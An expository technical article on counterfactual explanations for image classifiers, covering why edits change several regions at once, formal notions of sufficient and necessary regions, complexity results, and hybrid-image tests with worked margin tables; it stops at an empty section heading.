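# When several image regions change at once in a counterfactual explanation: testing whether one region is enough to flip a classifier's decision

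## Why do counterfactual images change several things at once?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its decision is the class with the highest score. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the image that the classifier puts in another class, and it shows what would have to look different for the decision to change. The original is called the factual image, the edited version is the counterfactual image, and the class that the edit aims for is the target class. The decision flips when the highest-scoring class changes from the original class to the target class. The explanation is meant to let a person compare the two images and see what the decision depended on.

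*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with a photograph of a jay, which the classifier labels correctly. The target class is bulbul, another kind of songbird. An editing method that can change any part of the photograph produces a realistic image, close to the original, that the classifier labels a bulbul. But the edit changes the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and even the copyright caption.

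Someone who knows birds will look at the head and feathers and conclude that the classifier tells the two species apart roughly as a birdwatcher does. Someone who has read about classifiers that exploit watermarks will look at the caption. The pair of images doesn't settle which changes mattered, or even show that all four did. Four changes, each present or absent, make sixteen possible images, and the pair shows the classifier's decision only for the image with no changes and the image with all four. The head alone might have flipped the decision, or the head and the feathers might each have been enough. The new caption might have done nothing, or it might have lowered the score for bulbul while the feathers more than made up for it. Sobieski and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, since viewers tend to fill in the other fourteen cases with what they already believe. They describe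 the same problem with a picture of lemons and other fruit, where an unconstrained edit towards the class "orange" makes small changes to every object.

### The search problem

Most methods for making counterfactual images start from some version of one optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the factual image, $x'$ for a candidate counterfactual image, and $m(x')$ for the margin, which is the classifier's score for the target class minus its score for the original class. The problem is then

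$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x') > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}.$$

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives it in this form for two classes, except that the sign of the score differs. With more than two classes, the target class must also score higher than all the others.

The distance $d$ keeps the edit small. It may add up the differences between pixels, or it may compare the two images through the internal features of another neural network. The condition on the margin ensures that the classifier's decision flips. The set $\mathcal{M}$, which the literature calls the data manifold, contains the images that could plausibly occur. Without this restriction, the search could flip the decision by adding noise that no person can see. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided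 Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on undefended classifiers often do this.

Programs rarely solve this problem exactly. Instead, they turn the conditions into penalties and add them up. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of three terms, one for the target class, one for the perceptual difference from the factual image and one for the difference in pixels. A person wants one concept change, meaning a change they could name, such as darker feathers or an added beard, but neither the formula nor the penalties count such changes.

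Counterfactual methods usually meet the realism condition with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise. During training, the program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a clean image $x$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, with squared error as its loss. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit an existing image, it adds noise only part of the way (Guo and colleagues start at step 60 of 200) and then removes it, so that the broad layout survives while details can change. At each removal step, it also shifts the image slightly to raise the classifier's score for the target class, a technique called classifier guidance. *Diffusion Models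 for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), by Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie, introduced this approach to counterfactual images as DiME, and many later methods modify it.

### Small edits are not simple edits

The distance term often encourages needless changes. Suppose a classifier's margin is $-1$ on the factual image and rises by the amount of change in each of ten cues. Changing one cue by 1 brings the margin to zero, at the edge of a flip, and so does changing all ten by 0.1. If $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, it equals 1 for the single change but $\sqrt{10 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 0.32, for the ten small changes together, so the search will choose the ten small changes. If $d$ is instead the sum of absolute differences, it is the same for both edits, and if one cue affects the margin slightly more than the others, changing that cue alone gives the smallest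 distance.

Measuring distance as a sum of absolute differences only partly solves the problem of several cues changing at once, because methods usually apply it to pixels rather than cues. Recolouring a full head of hair changes more pixels than adding glasses does, so a pixel penalty favours changes that cover a small area, whether or not they are easy to understand. Qiao and colleagues report that such penalties work at a global level but often leave colour shifts, distorted shapes and new spurious attributes.

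Bender and colleagues argue that the goal should be corrected to put sparsity (few concept changes) ahead of minimality (a small distance from the original image). Their example is a photograph of a person that already lies on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", so almost any change will flip the decision. The smallest edit may be a faint combination of unrelated pixels, which solves the optimisation problem but explains nothing. A pronounced change to only the mouth is a larger edit but a far better explanation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets the same ideal of one changed concept per counterfactual image.

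In the same paper, Bender and colleagues (2025) tested their method on synthetic images that vary in only four ways: the brightness of a small square, the brightness of the background, and the square's two coordinates. The method normally keeps edits sparse with a penalty on absolute pixel differences and a step that restores original pixels in parts of the image. Their sparsity score compares the largest change among the four factors with the average of the others, and reaches 100 when only one factor has changed. The score was 95.4 with the sparsity mechanism on and 61.7 with it off. The flip rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the target class, was 100 percent both times, so the difference in sparsity could not be detected from the flip rate alone.

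### Changes that the generator brings along

The diffusion model also introduces changes. Some combinations of attributes are common in its training images and others are rare, and its output reflects this. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) gives an example using a model that predicts a number, here a person's apparent age, instead of a class. To make a young face look old to this model, one of the two editing methods frequently added glasses. The generator may tend to put glasses on older faces, or the age model may treat glasses as a sign of age. The edited face looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes another test. The study compared the age model's predictions for original and edited images and reported a spurious correlation in that model.

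Simultaneous changes are harder to interpret when the generator and the classifier were trained on different data. Sobieski and colleagues object to using Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to explain classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images and the classifier on about 1 million, so the generator can add realistic details that were absent from the classifier's training data. If such a detail flips the decision, it is unclear what we can learn from that about the classifier's normal behaviour.

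Counterfactual edits change more things at once in varied scenes than in faces. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of freight cars and passenger cars along a single learned direction that stood for rail tracks, and many of the edits recomposed the whole scene. They suggest, but say they have not tested, that photographs of such subjects fall into separate groups with no gradual path between them, so the generator may have to jump from one group to another to reach the target class.

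### Guidance acts on the whole image

Classifier guidance uses a gradient, a list with one number for each colour value of each pixel. Each number measures how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. Few of these numbers are exactly zero, so a program that adds the gradient to the image at every step changes the branch and the caption as well as the bird, though less strongly. Denoising also redraws the entire picture, because the noise covered all of it, so a small detail such as lettering can change even without the classifier's influence.

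Guo and colleagues drew heatmaps of how much each pixel changed at each step as a face went from not smiling to smiling. Without a mask (a map of the pixels that may change), the updates spread across the image. They also ran DiME five times on the same faces with different random noise. The results differed from one another far more than those of their own masked method, with an average perceptual distance of 0.21 against 0.04. They think much of this variation is in irrelevant background. If so, a viewer who sees only one of the five images will see changes that another run would not have made.

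They also counted attributes. The usual measure, as *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes it, relies on a second network that recognises facial attributes in CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 attribute labels per image. The measure is the mean number of those attributes that differ between the factual and the counterfactual image. For the smile task, Guo and colleagues obtained these figures with variants of their method:

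| Variant | Mean attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak guidance, no mask | 6.15 | 55.2% |
| Strong guidance, no mask | 5.71 | 100% |
| Fixed mask | 2.98 | 99.7% |
| Masks that follow the gradient at each step | 2.78 | 100% |

Limiting where the edit may act more than halves the number of changed attributes without reducing the number of flips, so on average, more than half of the attribute changes in the unmasked images were unnecessary for reaching the target class. The count does not fall to one, and it probably should not, because a person who starts to smile also raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so some of the remaining changes are part of the smile. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that masks that follow the gradient can land in the wrong place on ImageNet, where there are many classes and the gradients are noisy. FastDiME, the faster successor of DiME, derives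 its mask from pixel differences, and *FiRe* (2026) still describes FastDiME's spatial locality as limited.

### Sometimes the classifier does use several cues

Some joint changes occur because the classifier relies on several features, so a better editing method would not remove them. Bender and colleagues (2025) show a classifier for blond hair that changes its decision if the hair gets darker or the person gets a beard. Blond hair and female faces were correlated in its training data, and the classifier learned to use both.

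For such a classifier, the shortest path across the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero, runs at right angles to the boundary and changes every cue the score depends on to some extent, as in the example with the ten cues. Bender and colleagues (2026) found that a method that takes this path changes hair colour, gender and make-up in one edit. They also describe classifiers that depend about equally on two cues. Changing only one cue leaves the other as evidence for the original class, so the decision flips only about half the time, while changing both flips it reliably but the edit is no longer sparse. This conflict comes from the classifier, so improving the generator doesn't remove it.

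A low count of changed attributes is an uncertain sign of quality. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie concluded in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that scoring methods by sparsity conflicts with detecting spurious correlations, and they proposed another measure, Correlation Difference. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives the formula. For each attribute, it computes the correlation between changes in that attribute and changes in the one under study (such as smiling), once over the factual images and once over the counterfactual images, then adds up the absolute differences between the two. Lower values are better. In the comparison that Guo and colleagues compiled for smiles on CelebA, the method with the fewest changed attributes (2.24) had the highest Correlation Difference (2.78). Both measures depend on a second network that recognises attributes, and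 neither tests which changes the classifier under study responded to.

Qiao and colleagues make the opposite choice by adding a penalty that keeps spurious factors fixed during the edit, although they grant that the classifier may rely on those factors. They argue that changing a traffic sign's shape to turn "stop" into "go" is far less informative than changing its content. This approach is reasonable for showing realistically how the world would have to differ, but it seems wrong for learning what the classifier does. If the classifier relies on the sign's shape, an edit that keeps the shape fixed hides the fault that an engineer would need to find.

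## What does it mean for one region to be sufficient or necessary?

An engineer who compares the jay with its bulbul counterfactual and calls the head "sufficient" could mean one of three things. She could mean that pasting only the new head into the original photograph flips the decision. She could mean that some realistic head would flip it, whether or not a program has drawn that head yet. Or she could mean that the classifier still outputs "jay" for the original head on a blank background. Researchers use "sufficient" for all three claims. The third is about keeping the decision rather than flipping it, and it can be true when the other two are false.

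Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use "sufficient" in both senses in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They define a "sufficient explanation" as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the predicted class on a masked background, but they also look for the least evidence that is "sufficient to change" a prediction.

### Definitions

The classifier is $f$, the factual image $x$ has class $c = f(x)$, and the target class is $t$. A region $R$ is a set of pixels, and $\bar R$ contains all other pixels. The image $(z_R; x_{\bar R})$ takes the pixels in $R$ from an image $z$ and the rest from $x$. The new content $z_R$ is the fill. As before, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of plausible images, and a fill is admissible if the whole resulting image lies in $\mathcal{M}$.

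Take a finished counterfactual image $x'$. Its change inside $R$ is a sufficient change if it flips the decision alone:

$$f(x'_R; x_{\bar R}) = t.$$

The change is a necessary change if putting the original pixels back undoes the flip:

$$f(x_R; x'_{\bar R}) \neq t.$$

Neither formula has a quantifier. Each concerns one image, and one run of the classifier settles it.

A sufficient region is one for which at least one admissible fill works:

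$$\exists z:\; (z_R; x_{\bar R}) \in \mathcal{M} \;\text{ and }\; f(z_R; x_{\bar R}) = t.$$

A single successful fill proves this. A single failed fill doesn't refute it, because a different one might have worked.

A necessary region is one that every admissible counterfactual alters in at least one pixel:

$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{M}:\; f(x') = t \;\Rightarrow\; x'_R \neq x_R.$$

A preserving region keeps the original class when something else replaces the rest of the image. The weak version uses one fixed replacement $b$, such as uniform black, and the strict version allows every replacement:

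$$f(x_R; b_{\bar R}) = c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \forall z:\; f(x_R; z_{\bar R}) = c.$$

A region's ability to preserve the class is independent of its ability to flip it, even when preservation is strict. Suppose a classifier outputs "jay" whenever the head or the wings look like a jay's. The original head then preserves the class whatever happens to the wings, but no new head can flip the decision, because the original wings are enough for "jay". If the classifier instead requires both the head and the wings to look like a jay's, a new head can flip the decision, but keeping the original head no longer guarantees the class when the wings change.

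### The names in the literature

Logicians who study classifiers use other names for these properties. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set of features a sufficient reason if fixing them keeps the class the same however the others are set. They call a set a contrastive reason if changing only its features can change the class. An abductive explanation is a sufficient reason that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and a contrastive explanation is a contrastive reason that is minimal in the same way. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a contrastive explanation "weak" if it may contain redundant features.

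*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes sufficient reasons by how the features outside the reason are replaced. A baseline sufficient reason keeps the predicted class under one fixed replacement. A robust one keeps it under every replacement within a given distance of the original input, and a probabilistic one keeps it with at least a given probability under random replacements.

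*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) starts from the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. The paper defines a single-context sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class when a mask covers everything else, and a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class.

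| Claim about $R$ | What has to hold | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient change | The given fill of $R$ flips the decision | Necessary explanation, if the fill is a mask and $R$ is minimal |
| Sufficient region | Some admissible fill of $R$ flips the decision | Contrastive reason; contrastive explanation if minimal |
| Preserving region, one fill | The class survives one fixed fill of $\bar R$ | Baseline sufficient reason; single-context sufficient explanation if minimal |
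| Preserving region, every fill | The class survives every fill of $\bar R$ | Sufficient reason; abductive explanation if minimal |
| Necessary region | No admissible fill of $\bar R$ reaches the target class | Sufficient reason, if every fill is admissible and any other class counts as a flip |

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" swap because the literature mostly explains why the classifier chose the original class, while a counterfactual explanation shows what would change that choice. If keeping the head unchanged guarantees "jay", the head is sufficient for "jay", and any edit that flips the decision must change the head. The logicians' sufficient reason is therefore a necessary region for a flip. What Kelly and Chockler call a necessary explanation is a change that is sufficient to cause one.

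The match can fail when there are more than two classes. A region can be necessary for reaching "bulbul" without guaranteeing "jay", since an edit elsewhere might produce "magpie".

### How necessity and sufficiency fit together

For a fixed factual image, target class and set of admissible images, a few relations follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for any classifier.

A region $R$ is necessary exactly when its complement $\bar R$ is not sufficient. If $R$ is not necessary, some admissible counterfactual leaves $R$ unchanged. That image differs from $x$ only in $\bar R$, so it is a successful fill of $\bar R$, and $\bar R$ is sufficient. Conversely, if $\bar R$ is sufficient, it has a successful fill, which is a counterfactual that leaves $R$ unchanged, so $R$ is not necessary. An engineer can therefore show that the head is not necessary by keeping it fixed and finding a counterfactual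 that changes only the rest of the image.

Enlarging a sufficient region keeps it sufficient, as long as pixels in the region are allowed to stay unchanged. The fill that worked for the smaller region still works if the added pixels keep their original values. If everything in the region must change, the larger region may not be sufficient. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, gives an example with three yes-or-no features, where changing the second feature flips the decision but changing all three does not. The same can happen when a test blacks out a region completely.

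Every necessary region overlaps every sufficient region. If $S$ is sufficient, some admissible counterfactual alters pixels only in $S$. If $N$ is necessary, that counterfactual must also alter a pixel in $N$, so that pixel lies in both regions.

Therefore, if two sufficient regions don't overlap, neither is necessary. Suppose some new head changes the classifier's decision from "jay" to "bulbul", and so does some new tail. To be necessary, the head region would have to overlap the tail region, and it doesn't. Finding one such change in each region proves that neither is necessary.

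Which regions are sufficient or necessary depends on which fills are admissible. Allowing more fills can only add sufficient regions and remove necessary ones. If any pixel values are allowed, a search may find that many small regions are sufficient, because of the invisible noise discussed in the previous section. If no admissible counterfactual exists, no region is sufficient and every region is vacuously necessary.

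A necessary region also differs from a necessary change. If $R$ is a necessary region, restoring its original pixels in any counterfactual undoes the flip, provided the restored image is admissible. But a change to $R$ can be necessary in one counterfactual even if $R$ is not a necessary region, because another counterfactual may flip the decision without changing $R$.

### Two changes and their possible patterns

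Suppose a counterfactual image contains two changes, A and B, in separate regions. An engineer can make each change alone and then both together. The table gives an invented margin for each case. The factual image has a margin of $-1$, and a positive margin means the decision has flipped.

| Pattern | A alone | B alone | Both | Sufficient changes | Necessary changes in the double edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
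| Only A flips | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | A | A |
| Either flips | +1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | A and B | Neither |
| Only both together flip | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Neither | A and B |
| Each flips alone, the two together do not | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | A and B | None to test, as there is no flip |

In the "either" pattern, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing only A or only B leaves the decision flipped. An engineer who only tried removals would conclude that neither change mattered, although each was enough to flip the decision. The blond-hair classifier from the previous section, which changes its decision for darker hair or for a beard, could produce this pattern if one edit made both changes. In the "only both" pattern, an engineer who only tried each change alone would miss that both are needed, because neither flips the decision by itself.

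Simple addition explains the top three patterns. In the "either" row, for example, each change adds 2 to the margin. Addition can't explain the last row, because if A and B each raise the margin by more than 1, the sum of their effects must also lift it above zero. The two changes must therefore interact, as they would in a classifier that separates cats with matching eyes from cats with odd eyes. If a cat has matching eyes that aren't blue, turning either eye blue flips the decision, but turning both blue doesn't, because the eyes still match.

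The last pattern in the table can occur for changes but not for regions. The two eyes together are still a sufficient region, because an admissible fill may recolour one eye and leave the other unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a pattern missing from the table, in which changing A flips the decision and also changing B cancels the effect. A single failed edit to both regions therefore does not show whether the combined region is sufficient.

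### Minimal regions and hitting sets

The whole image is a sufficient region whenever any counterfactual exists, so the interesting sufficient regions are small ones, in either of two senses. A sufficient region is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and smallest if no region with fewer pixels is sufficient. Bertossi calls the corresponding counterfactuals s-explanations and c-explanations. Every smallest region is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal region can be large. For example, a program that shrinks a region until any further removal would make it insufficient may stop at half the image, even though a small patch elsewhere would have been enough.

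Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would break this property.

Their running example is a model that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. Its rules give "reads" if the text is short and, in addition, either the thread is new or the user knows the author. Take a short text in a new thread by a known author, for which the model predicts "reads". There are two minimal ways to flip this prediction:

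- change the length;
- change both the thread and the author.

The changes {length} and {thread, author} are both subset-minimal, but only {length} is the smallest. A hitting set must contain a feature from each, so it must contain the length and also the thread or the author. The minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, are the two abductive explanations. The prediction is guaranteed if the text is short and the thread is new, or if the text is short and the user knows the author. Ignatiev and colleagues call {length, thread} the only abductive explanation, which is a slip, since their rules and their theorem both also give {length, author}.

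Ignatiev and colleagues state the duality only for flips to any other class, not for flips to a chosen target, because an abductive explanation guarantees the original class. If necessity is defined relative to the target, the duality also holds for a chosen target. A region $N$ is then necessary exactly when $\bar N$ is not sufficient. By the enlargement result, this is equivalent to no sufficient region fitting inside $\bar N$, which means that $N$ overlaps every sufficient region. The minimal necessary regions are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient regions, for any target and any fixed set of admissible images.

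Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model of 100 decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. For a real 6, they found many pixels, some near the edge, that could each flip the prediction when changed alone. Each of these pixels is a sufficient region by itself, so every necessary region must contain all of them. They attribute the finding to the generated digits, some of which have grey pixels at the edge, where real digits rarely do. Their method let a pixel take any of 16 brightness values and did not require the changed image to look realistic.

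### How small are preserving regions?

Kelly and Chockler measured preserving regions with ReX, a program that needs only the classifier's outputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the program and its theory. ReX divides the image into four parts, masks different combinations of them, and records which combinations keep the class. It then subdivides the parts that helped keep the class and repeats the process from new random divisions. This gives every pixel a score, called its responsibility, that estimates its influence. Finally, ReX adds pixels to a masked image in order of score until the original class returns.

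Kelly and Chockler find what they call a complete explanation by changing two images in parallel. The program adds the highest-scoring pixels to one image and removes them from the other, which starts as the full photograph. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. The chosen pixels then keep the class on a masked background, and masking them in the full photograph changes it.

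Kelly and Chockler tested three classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) on images from ImageNet, PascalVOC and ECSSD, masking pixels with a constant value of 0. Across all of them, ReX needed an average of 2,173 pixels to keep the class, or about 4 percent of the image. Chockler and colleagues give a similar range of 3 to 5 percent. Kelly and Chockler also ordered the pixels with two other explanation tools. Keeping the class took about 14 percent of the image with LIME's ordering. With Grad-CAM's, it took about 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465 on Swin_t, so the size of a preserving region depends on the tool as well as the classifier.

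Restoring the original confidence took far more of the image, about 53 percent with ReX, 54 percent with LIME and 59 percent with Grad-CAM. One photograph of a washbasin shows why the numbers differ so much. The classifier labelled the full image "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. It gave the small preserving region the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which was enough because every other class scored even lower. Matching the original confidence took 82 percent of the picture. A figure of 4 percent therefore means that a few pixels can put the right class on top when almost nothing else is visible, not that the classifier ignores the other 96 percent.

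Enlarging a preserving region of this kind can also stop it from preserving the label. Kelly and Chockler show a small patch of a ladybug photograph that is enough for the label "ladybug" on a masked background. When they add a few more original pixels to the patch (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the label becomes "eft", a young newt. The full photograph is again classified as "ladybug". Strict sufficiency is easier to reason about because it requires the label to hold under every fill. Fixing more pixels only reduces the possible fills, so an enlarged region stays sufficient.

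The eft example also shows that the patch is not a necessary region, if a mask counts as an admissible fill and a change to any other class counts as a flip. Masking everything except the patch and the few added pixels changes the class without altering the patch.

When a class means that something is absent, a preserving region may be uninformative. Kelly and Chockler note that if a fully masked image already has the original class, the minimal preserving region is empty. Kelly and colleagues find such explanations less useful for scans that a classifier labels as tumour-free, and use counterfactual images for those scans instead.

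### Which of the equivalences hold?

Kelly and Chockler also claim that their causal definitions are equivalent to the logicians' definitions. Full equivalence would let either field use the other's results, but some of the lemmas need correction.

One lemma equates abductive explanations with pixel sets that keep the class in every context. This is correct if the contexts include every possible fill, but not if they include only the ways of masking parts of the image with one fixed value. ReX approximates the second case, so the regions it finds are not guaranteed to keep the class under other fills.

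Another lemma equates contrastive explanations with single-context sufficient explanations. A two-pixel classifier refutes it. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" only if both pixels are 1, both pixels in the image are 1, and masking a pixel sets it to 0. Keeping "yes" requires both pixels, so the only sufficient explanation is the pair. Changing either pixel gives "no", so each pixel alone is a contrastive explanation. These match Kelly and Chockler's necessary explanations instead. The lemma can be repaired by starting from the masked image and asking which pixels must be restored to change the class to "yes", but that explains the masked image rather than the original.

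They also make a smaller error, reversing an inclusion. They state that every set that keeps the class in many contexts, including the fully masked one, lies inside some single-context explanation. Each such set actually contains a single-context explanation, because it keeps the class in the masked context and so contains a minimal set that does.

Their result on overlap still holds. Any set of pixels that keeps the class under every partial masking of the other pixels shares at least one pixel with any set whose masking changes the class. This is the same overlap between necessary and sufficient regions, with masking as the only way to fill a region.

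### How hard are minimal regions to find?

Checking whether a patch keeps the class on one masked background takes one run of the classifier. Checking that the patch is minimal is much harder. Testing the removal of each single pixel is not enough, because a much smaller subset might work even if every such removal fails. This is possible because enlarging a region that preserves the class can stop it from doing so. A patch of 2,173 pixels has about $10^{654}$ subsets. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete for all their definitions. In a co-NP problem, every wrong "yes" has a short disproof, here a smaller set that also works, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. For explanations over many contexts, their proof needs the input to list the contexts, because otherwise even checking the smaller set could take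 too long.

They extend the result to abductive and contrastive explanations, but this step looks wrong because it relies on the faulty lemma and conflicts with an earlier theorem. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) proved that recognising an abductive explanation of a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, is complete for the class $D^P$. The problem combines a co-NP question, whether the class stays the same under every fill, with an NP question, whether removing each feature on its own would let some fill change the class. Both results could hold only if NP and co-NP were the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

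Finding the smallest region is harder still. For a common type of neural network, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that finding a smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete. Because a robust reason must preserve the decision under every fill, finding a smallest one is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in the worst case. For random forests, *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) also places the search for a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features in $\Sigma_2^P$. Programs such as ReX therefore only approximate the smallest region.

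*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) describes a test that takes less computation because it considers only the examples in a dataset. A set of feature values passes if every example that shares those values has the same class. This works for tables with a few categories per column, but it would be of little use for photographs. Two different photographs almost never agree on every pixel of a region, so almost any region would pass.

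It is easier to confirm that a region is sufficient for a flip than to show that it is not. Finding a smallest sufficient region is NP-hard for neural networks, according to results that Bassan, Huang and Katz review, although it is easy for a single decision tree. But once a search has found a fill that flips the decision, one run of the classifier confirms the flip, leaving only the question of whether the fill is admissible. Showing that a region is not sufficient requires ruling out a flip for every admissible fill.

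## Which changes in a finished counterfactual were needed?

A finished counterfactual image already contains the fills, so an engineer doesn't have to search for them. She can learn which changes the flip needed by adding and removing them. She divides the pixels that differ between the factual and the counterfactual image into $k$ regions, such as a bird's head, its body and the twig it sits on. Taking each region from one image or the other gives $2^k$ hybrid images, including the two originals, and she runs the classifier on all of them.

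The new head is sufficient if a hybrid with only that change flips the classifier's decision, and necessary if a hybrid with every other change does not. Testing ten regions both ways takes 20 hybrids. Building every combination takes 1,024, but it also shows how the changes interact.

The regions have to cover every changed pixel. A diffusion model slightly alters almost the whole picture, so an engineer who outlines only the visible changes needs one more region for everything else. Without it, a hybrid containing every outlined change still differs from the counterfactual image and might not flip the decision. The answer also depends on how she divides the image. A new head may be enough to flip the decision even if neither the new beak nor the new crown is enough alone.

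### A worked example

Suppose an edit turns a jay into a bulbul by changing the head, the body and the twig. The new head adds 3 to the margin, the new body 2 and the new twig 0.5. Changing the head and body together adds 1 more. The table applies these invented effects to two photographs with starting margins of −4 and −1.5.

| Changes made | Margin, first photograph | Margin, second photograph |
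|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Head | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Body | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Twig | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Head and body | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Head and twig | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Body and twig | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| All three | +2.5 | +5.0 |

In the first photograph, no single change is sufficient. Restoring the old head in the full edit lowers the margin to −1.5, and restoring the old body lowers it to −0.5, so both changes are necessary. Restoring the old twig leaves the margin at +2, so the twig change is not necessary.

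The second photograph is another case of overdetermination. Changing either the head or the body is sufficient to flip the decision, and no single change is necessary, because the decision stays flipped whichever one the engineer removes. She has to restore both the head and the body to undo the flip.

A common way to summarise such a table is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It gives each change its average contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. Write $m(S)$ for the margin when the changes in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $k$ changes. The value of change $i$ is

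$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)\bigr].$$

The new head adds 3 to the margin if it comes before the new body and 4 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 3.5. By the same reasoning, the body's value is 2.5 and the twig's is 0.5. The three values add up to 6.5, the total rise in the margin.

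These values are the same for both photographs, because the formula uses only differences between margins and the starting margin cancels out. But the decision flips in the first photograph only if both the head and the body change, while in the second either change is enough. A contribution score therefore doesn't show whether a change is sufficient or necessary. Scoring the flip itself, with 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, doesn't show this either, because the head and the body get one half each and the twig gets zero in both photographs. Responsibility scores, from the theory of actual causation, are another way to handle overdetermination.

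The table also gives the interaction between the head and the body, which is the margin with both changes, minus the margins with each change alone, plus the starting margin. In the first photograph, this is $2 - (-1) - (-2) + (-4) = 1$. For ten regions, measuring the interaction for every pair takes 56 images, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination, but it misses effects that appear only when three or more changes occur together.

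### Swapping parts between photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a related test that needs no image generator. It takes the new content from a donor image, a real photograph that the classifier already puts in the target class, and looks for the fewest swaps that flip the decision.

The swaps take place inside the network. The early layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a feature map, a grid of cells that each hold a list of numbers, and the later layers compute the decision from that grid. If $F(x)$ is the feature map of the factual image and $F(y)$ that of the donor, the edited map is

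$$F^* = (1-a) \circ F(x) + a \circ P\,F(y).$$

The vector $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and the matrix $P$ determines which donor cell goes where. The aim is to flip the decision by replacing as few cells as possible.

Goyal and colleagues' bird classifier uses a 7 by 7 grid, which allows 2,401 single swaps and about 2.8 million pairs of swaps, so they search greedily. The program tries every single swap, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats this until the decision flips. They also tested a faster version that replaces the yes-or-no choices with adjustable weights. It found the same solution as the exhaustive search in about 80 percent of cases.

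A greedy search can use more swaps than necessary. Suppose the margin starts at −4, swap A adds 2, and swaps B and C add 1.5 each, plus another 1.5 when both are present. The search picks A first and ends up making all three swaps, although B and C would have been enough. The last swap is always necessary, since the decision hadn't flipped before it, but the search doesn't check whether the earlier ones are still needed.

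Goyal and colleagues needed an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits and 1.46 for Sanskrit characters. For CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, they needed 7.4 when they chose the target species at random and 5.3 when it resembled the original. When different donors came from the same species, the most influential cell in the factual image was the same 78 percent of the time, so its location depended only partly on the donor. This fell to 42 percent when the donors came from different species, which makes sense because each species differs from the original in different places.

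"Counterfactual Visual Explanations" also tested whether the explanations could teach people to recognise birds. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning practised telling two species apart, with feedback when they made a mistake. Their later test accuracy was 78.8 percent if the feedback had shown the swapped regions, 74.3 percent if it had shown a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 71.1 percent if it had only told them they were wrong. The advantage over the heatmap reached a confidence level of only 51 percent and the advantage over plain feedback 87 percent, both below the usual 95. Even a clear result would have shown only that the regions help people learn about birds, not that the classifier needed them.

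### Swapping like for like

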